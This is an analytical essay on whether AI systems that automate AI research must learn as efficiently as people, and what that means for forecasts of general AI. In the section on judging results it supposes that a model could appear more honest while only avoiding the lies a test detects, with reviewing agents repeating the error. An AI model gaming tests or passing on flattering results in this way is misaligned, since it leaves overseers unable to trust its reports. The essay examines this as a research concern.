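Sorting the results by the kind of work makes the contrast between these studies easier to see.

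| Kind of work | What AIs have done | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured result | About a 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code task; better methods than 28 researchers in the alignment study | The goal and the test |
| Engineering | All the engineering in both of Kirgis and colleagues' projects | The research question |
| Choosing questions | Found their own approaches in the alignment study, with no benefit from human ideas | The failures to study; at OpenAI, the research priorities |
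| Judging results | Chose between methods where benchmarks could compare them | The verdict on both open-ended projects |

The lower rows of the table rest on less evidence. None of these studies let an AI choose the subject of a research programme and then checked a year later whether it had chosen well. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the main question, so their study didn't test whether the agents would have thought of it. But answering a broad question requires many smaller choices, such as which explanation to test first and when to abandon an approach, and the agents may have failed at these.

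Judging results is also harder to study than optimisation, because someone has to be able to recognise the right verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could be a serious problem for automated alignment research, much of which consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AIs could therefore produce convincing work that contains systematic errors, which neither people nor other AIs notice. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage, so this could happen even if every AI involved were trying to help.

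Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has made a model more honest. The model may instead have learned to avoid only the kinds of lies that the test can detect. Other agents that review the report using the same test will repeat any mistake. Such errors are less likely to stay undetected in capabilities research. If a method doesn't make training cheaper, the company will usually find out when it uses the method at full scale, although this may take months of computing time.

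Poor judgement may therefore do less damage in building more capable AI than in checking whether it is safe. This supports the view that AIs will automate capabilities research before they have human-like judgement. But a company that kept wasting full-scale runs on false discoveries would have good reason to want human researchers back, and its AIs would then not meet Greenblatt's standard.

### Why do agents still fail at open-ended research?

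The agents that failed at open-ended research may have been poor at learning or judgement, or may have had too little training on this kind of work. Their failure is direct evidence that research needs efficient learning only if poor learning caused it.

We would expect poor learning to show up over the course of a project. An agent that learns slowly might be misled by a faulty measurement on the second day and by the same fault on the fifth, when a person would have become suspicious. Poor judgement could ruin the project on the first day, before there was much to learn. For example, an agent might choose an experiment that would give the same result whether its hypothesis was true or false, even though it had enough information to see the problem.

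Companies have far more practice tasks for coding than for deciding which research results are worth believing. If a shortage of training data explains the failures, agents should do well at coding and optimisation, do badly at open-ended research, and improve at it once they have practised on many open-ended projects.

The results so far fit this pattern, but they also fit the other two explanations. A benchmark's scores filter out the bad ideas of an agent with poor judgement, and they let a slow learner keep trying until something works. An agent working on an open question has neither advantage. We therefore can't tell from the contrast between the alignment study and Kirgis and colleagues' projects which weakness was responsible, and the two studies also differed in their subjects and graders.

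Even if the agents fail at open-ended research because they have too few examples of it, inefficient learning may be the reason the shortage matters. A new doctoral student also has little experience of such research, but she can become competent after a few projects and some advice from her supervisor. A lack of examples is a much bigger problem for an AI that needs thousands of them.

Researchers could learn more by giving an agent ten related projects in a row, with its notes and the reviewers' comments available each time, and comparing how quickly its work improved with how quickly a student's does. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models need no more actions than people to learn small games, which suggests that some agents might do better than we would expect from their training. But players can see when they have completed a level of a game, while a research project may end without anybody being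 sure what it has established.

OpenAI could sort the occasions when people stepped in according to the kind of help the agents needed. If people mostly had to repeat facts they had already given the agents, that would suggest poor learning or memory. If they mostly had to correct plans that made no sense given what the agents already knew, that would suggest poor judgement. OpenAI can't tell which problem it has from the total share of tasks that needed help.

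According to Mowshowitz, the data Anthropic shared with METR included past improvements in data efficiency and internal documents on autonomous research. Those records might show whether Anthropic's models have begun to learn more from each example or have mainly had more practice, but none of METR's headline findings addresses this.

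## What changes in forecasts if the claim is true or false?

If a company's AIs outperform its best researchers, how efficiently those AIs learn matters to forecasters mainly because it affects how soon they or their successors could also run a payroll office or negotiate a supply contract. That could happen sooner if efficient learning comes with superhuman research ability than if the AIs still have to invent it.

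### Two orders of events

If the strong version of Greenblatt's claim is true, nobody can build a superhuman AI researcher until AIs learn about as much from each example as people do. Such a researcher could start on other work straight away. To take over payroll, for example, it would read the manuals, watch a clerk for a few weeks, make some mistakes and improve.

If the claim is false, a company could have superhuman AI researchers that still needed thousands of examples to learn any new skill. These AIs would have to invent a more efficient way of learning, and then get some experience of each job, before they could take over most other work.

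If the claim is false, AIs may outperform people at AI research before they have general ability, but general ability may still arrive sooner than if the claim is true. Suppose AIs could outperform the best researchers in 2028 without learning efficiently, and would then need a year to invent efficient learning. AIs that learn as efficiently as people would arrive in 2029. If the claim is true, there would be no superhuman AI researchers to speed up the search, so people helped by weaker AIs would have to invent efficient learning, which might take them until 2033. A forecaster who comes to believe the claim should therefore expect a shorter gap between superhuman research and general ability, but perhaps a later date for both.

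*AI 2027* describes AIs that start 2027 about as data-efficient as the models of 2025 and are more data-efficient than people by the end of the year. A reader asked whether the scenario's AIs learn to improve themselves rapidly before they learn efficiently. If so, the reader expected people to be prized for handling problems that come up only once, repair technicians to be extremely valuable, and much of the built environment to start looking like an Amazon warehouse, to protect robots from surprises. One of the authors answered that this would happen only if AIs stayed worse than people at learning for a long time.

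In the scenario, thousands of copies of an AI with excellent knowledge of both the brain and AI algorithms do research until the newest agent is only about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain. Its authors meant to write "data-efficiency" but couldn't settle on a good definition, so the scenario has no figure for how many examples its AIs need. The reader replied that the story depended on whether agents that learn inefficiently can design successors that learn efficiently, and was inclined to bet that they can't.

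This exchange shows that the authors didn't think an intelligence explosion needed efficient learning to start. It doesn't settle whether their fictional AIs learn as well as people by the time they count as superhuman AI researchers, so it doesn't directly contradict Greenblatt.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its model, Kokotajlo explained why AI research might be automated before AIs learn efficiently. He thought much larger versions of current systems, trained on far longer and more varied tasks, could plausibly automate all or almost all of AI research. They might make up for needing so much data by learning from every deployed copy at once, and for lacking continual learning by using large collections of files, regular weight updates and quickly built practice environments. He expected methods for efficient and continual learning to follow soon after research sped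 up.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that when AIs first automate AI research, training could still become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. AI progress has recently been worth about a factor of ten a year, so closing that gap would take four years at the recent pace, or five months if the AIs work ten times as fast. But this estimate is about computing power, so as with the scenario's factor of 4,000, closing the gap wouldn't guarantee that AIs needed fewer examples.

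### From research to everything else in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model tracks how well AIs code and choose experiments, but not how well they do other cognitive work, such as accountancy. It still gives a date for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That date rests on an assumption about how far an AI's research ability must exceed that of a superhuman AI researcher before it counts as a TED-AI, measured in multiples of the gap between a median and a top human.

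This assumption can add months or years to the forecast. Suppose AIs' research ability rises by one such gap every four months. If TED-AI is two gaps above a superhuman AI researcher, it arrives eight months later, and if it is six gaps above, it arrives two years later.

This very rough conversion from research ability to general ability makes the most sense if Greenblatt is right. A system that already learns like a person can use the same ability in law or logistics, so we would expect progress in research to come with progress elsewhere. If efficient learning has to be invented separately, general ability could lag behind research ability for a while and then jump. In that case, a fixed conversion could give roughly the right date only by luck.

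The definition of TED-AI also makes learning matter. To qualify, a system dropped into the present day must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It doesn't have to do them all at once, or know a job such as payroll at the start, as long as it can learn it in time. Three months is plenty for a fast learner with good manuals and recordings of people at work, but very little for a job where it takes a year to find out whether each decision was right, unless experience from other work carries over.

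The model does not include a separate delay for collecting such experience. Lifland notes that it implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. In December 2025, he moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, and possible data bottlenecks were one of his two main reasons.

His timeline has since become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Suppose one of them gives the researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI 50%. If TED-AI can't come first and the researcher does arrive by then, TED-AI would have a 71% chance (50/70) of following before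 the year is over. That would leave very little time to invent efficient learning and collect data on thousands of jobs.

The update's simpler extrapolations use research taste, employees' reports of their own productivity, the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, and the speed-up that comes with each gain in benchmark scores. These are reasonable guides to when AIs might take over research, but none measures how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. The TED-AI forecast therefore depends more on the assumed link than the researcher forecast does.

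The definition of the milestone has also become less strict. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher had to be 30 times as fast as the best human. Lifland and colleagues now place the milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AIs. AIs could meet the new definition while people were still better at a few things, including learning. Someone could therefore expect the new milestone in 2027 and still think Greenblatt is right about the old one.

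### The same system or its successor?

A superhuman AI researcher could move to other work in two ways. It could learn the new job itself, as Greenblatt expects, or it could build a successor that can. Forecasters don't always separate the two. *AI 2027* combines them, since its AIs become efficient learners by redesigning themselves.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes a system that can "narrowly" take over AI research, and expects it to lead quickly to TED-AI because companies would use it to build better AIs. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks automating AI research could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Neither forecast requires the first automated researchers to learn like people.

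If the strong version of the claim is true, a government or company that wanted to stop AI development before wide automation would have to act earlier. Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher and then agrees not to train a successor. If the strong version is true, the agreement comes too late to prevent wide automation, because the existing system can already learn most office jobs. If the claim is false, the system remains a specialist and the agreement holds back most of the economic effects, provided it also covers further training of that system. Otherwise, with enough recordings of people working, the company could teach even an inefficient learner many jobs one by one.

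### Can a learning method carry over when skills don't?

Forethought expects three phases. First, companies scale up current methods until AIs match people at AI research. The AIs then improve rapidly inside a data centre, and finally they learn thousands of jobs across the economy. Forethought accepts that the AIs would know little about most of those jobs when the third phase starts, but thinks they could learn them quickly because learning methods carry over to new fields far better than what a network has already learned.

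AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is one of its examples. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can master either game from scratch. The transformer likewise spread from text to images, sound and robot control. People are the third example. A physicist can't step in for a doctor, but the same brain could have learned medicine. Evolution shaped that brain for hunting on the savanna, yet people can use it to study string theory.

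AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as training required, and both chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner. The transformer's success with images is better evidence that a design can work outside its original field, but the transformer still had to be trained on images. Neither case shows that a method that learns from few examples in one field will do so in another.

People do show this, though the comparison is tilted a little in their favor because people designed modern jobs. They created the forms, courses, tools and professions, and mostly kept what other people could learn. An AI that learns differently would have to fit into work that people arranged for themselves. Still, much of what people have mastered, such as the motion of planets, wasn't designed for them.

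Forethought sees four routes to an AI that needs as few real examples as a person does: better training methods, better learning in context, practice material that AIs create from a small amount of real data, and a search by huge numbers of AI researchers for an alternative to today's deep learning.

Having four routes is less reassuring if they share a weakness. If each has a 40% chance of working and they are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. But a model that misunderstands a new job could fail to learn it in context and also fill its own practice material with the same misunderstanding. The search for a new kind of AI is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the others, and the human brain shows that a system can think generally and learn from few examples.

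Forethought also proposes that a company develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different computer tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If the method did well, the company would try it on a few real-world tasks. If it did badly, the company would revise it and test it again. This would give the company a large advantage over evolution, which did not select hunters for their ability to learn algebra. But the company would need fresh tasks for each round, because a method revised many times against the same tests may come to suit only those tests.

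### How long would it take to collect the experience?

Even an excellent learner has to see some of the work. In Forethought's example, 1,000 people record their jobs for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, that is about 600 times as much experience as the employee needs. An AI could therefore need hundreds of times as many examples as a person and still learn a common job from the recordings, if watching people work is about as useful as doing the work.

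For a job that only one person does, by contrast, Forethought expects the AI to follow that person around like an apprentice, which produces only four months of experience in four months. An AI that learns as efficiently as a person could be useful after those four months, but one that needed 600 times as much experience would take centuries. Efficient learning therefore matters most for unusual jobs and for the peculiarities of a particular workplace.

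Companies may also refuse to let anyone record their work. A firm's records often give it its advantage over competitors, and an AI trained on them could later work for those competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay the firm more for the records than the firm expects to earn, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Or it could train a version of the AI that only that firm may use. The second offer is easier to accept, but the AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't pool experience from many firms.

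Neither deal works if the firm doesn't trust the AI company or if its employees refuse to train their replacement. Forethought thinks that holdouts in competitive industries would adopt AI soon after a rival did. It guesses that AIs would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Hospitals, courts and government offices face less competitive pressure, so the guess covers only part of the economy.

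### What if the data doesn't exist?

Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AIs confined to a data centre would appear to become superintelligent while mostly getting better at tests. He expects real ability outside coding to come from putting AIs to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

His first reason is that AIs seem to get good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AIs. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. If learning one skill brought others with it, companies wouldn't need to add them one at a time. But this is evidence about trained networks, which Forethought agrees transfer skills poorly. It doesn't show whether a better learning method would have the same problem.

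Reed's second reason is that most work leaves behind only descriptions. For instance, the internet has plenty of advice about the card game Dominion, but he finds that Claude plays it badly. He compares training on descriptions to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would learn more from the descriptions, but it would have nothing to learn from if nobody had recorded the work at all.

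Reed doesn't think simulation solves this, because AIs that have never seen a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is realistic. He adds that some data doesn't exist until people act. No one can look up how many cyclists would buy a new kind of insurance at a given price, because most cyclists haven't thought about it. The insurer has to offer it to find out. Reed takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no central planner could gather beforehand.

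Reed uses Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, to illustrate the problem. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within minutes of the start his plans have little to do with what is happening. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that has just left the data centre.

This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could know how to run every business before it has seen one, but a weaker argument against the idea that an AI could learn quickly. Reed says he rarely gets to play, but someone who plays five games in a month and learns as much from each as a good player does will probably lose the first and do much better in the fifth. Human founders can't look up what their customers want either, yet some succeed after a few attempts. Reed's argument therefore shows that AIs need some contact with the real world, but not that they need a lot.

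Reed's better argument against the idea that AIs could invent a perfect way of learning in isolation is that they need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two learning methods is better. Otherwise they may choose the one that does best on their own exercises. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs. If tests are that misleading in coding, where data is plentiful, they could be even more misleading in medicine or management.

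Some evidence suggests that AI companies have the same problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AIs manage much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. His comparison covers the length of tasks, not learning, so it doesn't show whether a new learning method would carry over to real work. But it suggests that a company should test such a method on real work before trusting its scores.

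### Months or years?

A July 2026 article on data bottlenecks in the news outlet Transformer presents both views. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AIs to solve sample efficiency fairly quickly and to do most of their learning in digital environments. Reed expects delays at every step. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, explained their work aloud and answered the AI's questions, he thinks that the first attempt would take months and fail, and that developers would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data before trying again.

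Reed's example is a good reason for caution about the four-month estimate, which covers only the recording. If a company needs four months to record and two to find out what went wrong, and goes through this three times, it needs 18 months. That is still much closer to Davidson's view than to the 20 years some sceptics consider possible. The process would take 20 years only if later rounds kept failing or the work itself was very slow to produce results.

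Self-driving cars are an example of slow feedback. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, as Transformer notes, while developers have spent decades on cars that learn in a similar way, because safety limits how quickly developers can test them on real roads. But these cars need far more practice than a teenager does, so their history doesn't show how long an AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would take.

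### Would a breakthrough in the laboratory replace most workers?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes seriously the possibility of AIs improving themselves, but he argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He gave his reasons in a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

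He divides the spread of AI into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products around them, early users learn to use those products, and finally organisations change to take advantage of them. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

His main example is the electric motor. Factories used to run on one large steam engine, with belts and gears carrying power to every machine. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when owners realized they could deliver power wherever they needed it and arranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new kinds of training, hiring and labour law.

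Efficient learning would weaken this comparison. People had to rebuild the factory around the motor because a motor can't learn how a factory works. A new employee can learn the existing routines. If AIs could do the same, a company could give them a vacant job without reorganising. Companies might still take decades to discover the best way to organise work around AIs, but they could replace people before then. Laws, liability and customers' preferences could still hold them back.

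Narayanan also qualifies his overall framework, which he thinks describes AI's effects well unless something such as self-improvement makes the future very different from the past. His talk is therefore a better argument about how fast people will reorganise their work than about what a superhuman AI researcher could learn.

### Where do these forecasts contradict each other?

Part of the dispute comes from using "automation" to mean different things. Forethought's estimate of a year is about when AIs could learn most work in competitive industries. AI as Normal Technology is about when organisations will have changed to make full use of AI. Both could be right if, for example, AIs learned to process insurance claims in 2029 and insurers took until 2045 to redesign themselves. The two views still conflict over the speed of adoption, since Forethought thinks competition would force companies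 to adopt AI quickly.

Although their conclusions differ, Forethought and Reed both think today's networks are poor at applying what they learn to new tasks, and both expect AIs to need real experience of most jobs. Reed says that automated AI research wouldn't by itself produce an AI that can run a large company. Forethought can accept that this would be true on the AI's first day outside the data centre.

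Forethought and Reed disagree about how AIs could develop an efficient learning method. Forethought thinks they could do it mainly on digital tasks, with a few real tasks as a check, and that the method would then work almost anywhere. Reed thinks AIs couldn't recognise a good method without a much wider range of real problems. If he is right, companies would have to put AIs to work widely before those AIs learned well, and the delay after AIs became superhuman at research would be long even if they were brilliant researchers.

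If Greenblatt's claim were true, it would remove much of this disagreement, because the superhuman AI researcher would already have a good method of learning. AIs would still need to see the work, but they wouldn't need a further invention. The method might still suit AI research especially well, so a company would want to test it in other fields first.

The table compares the two versions of the claim with its denial. It uses "superhuman" in the stricter sense, meaning that adding human researchers would barely help.

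| View | Order of events | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version: the AI learns about as much from each example as a person | Efficient learning arrives before or together with superhuman research, and other fields follow once the AI has seen some of the work | A superhuman AI researcher still needs far more examples than a person to learn unfamiliar tasks |
| Weak version: speed, copies and stored knowledge make up for slow learning | Superhuman research may come before efficient learning, and fields with plentiful practice follow before those with little | A superhuman AI researcher takes much longer, or costs much more, than people to master new skills, even with all its copies |
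| Neither version: the AI excels at research but is worse than people at acquiring new skills | Superhuman research comes first, then the AIs invent better learning, then they gather experience in other fields | AIs keep needing human researchers despite more practice and computing power, and stop needing them only once their learning improves |
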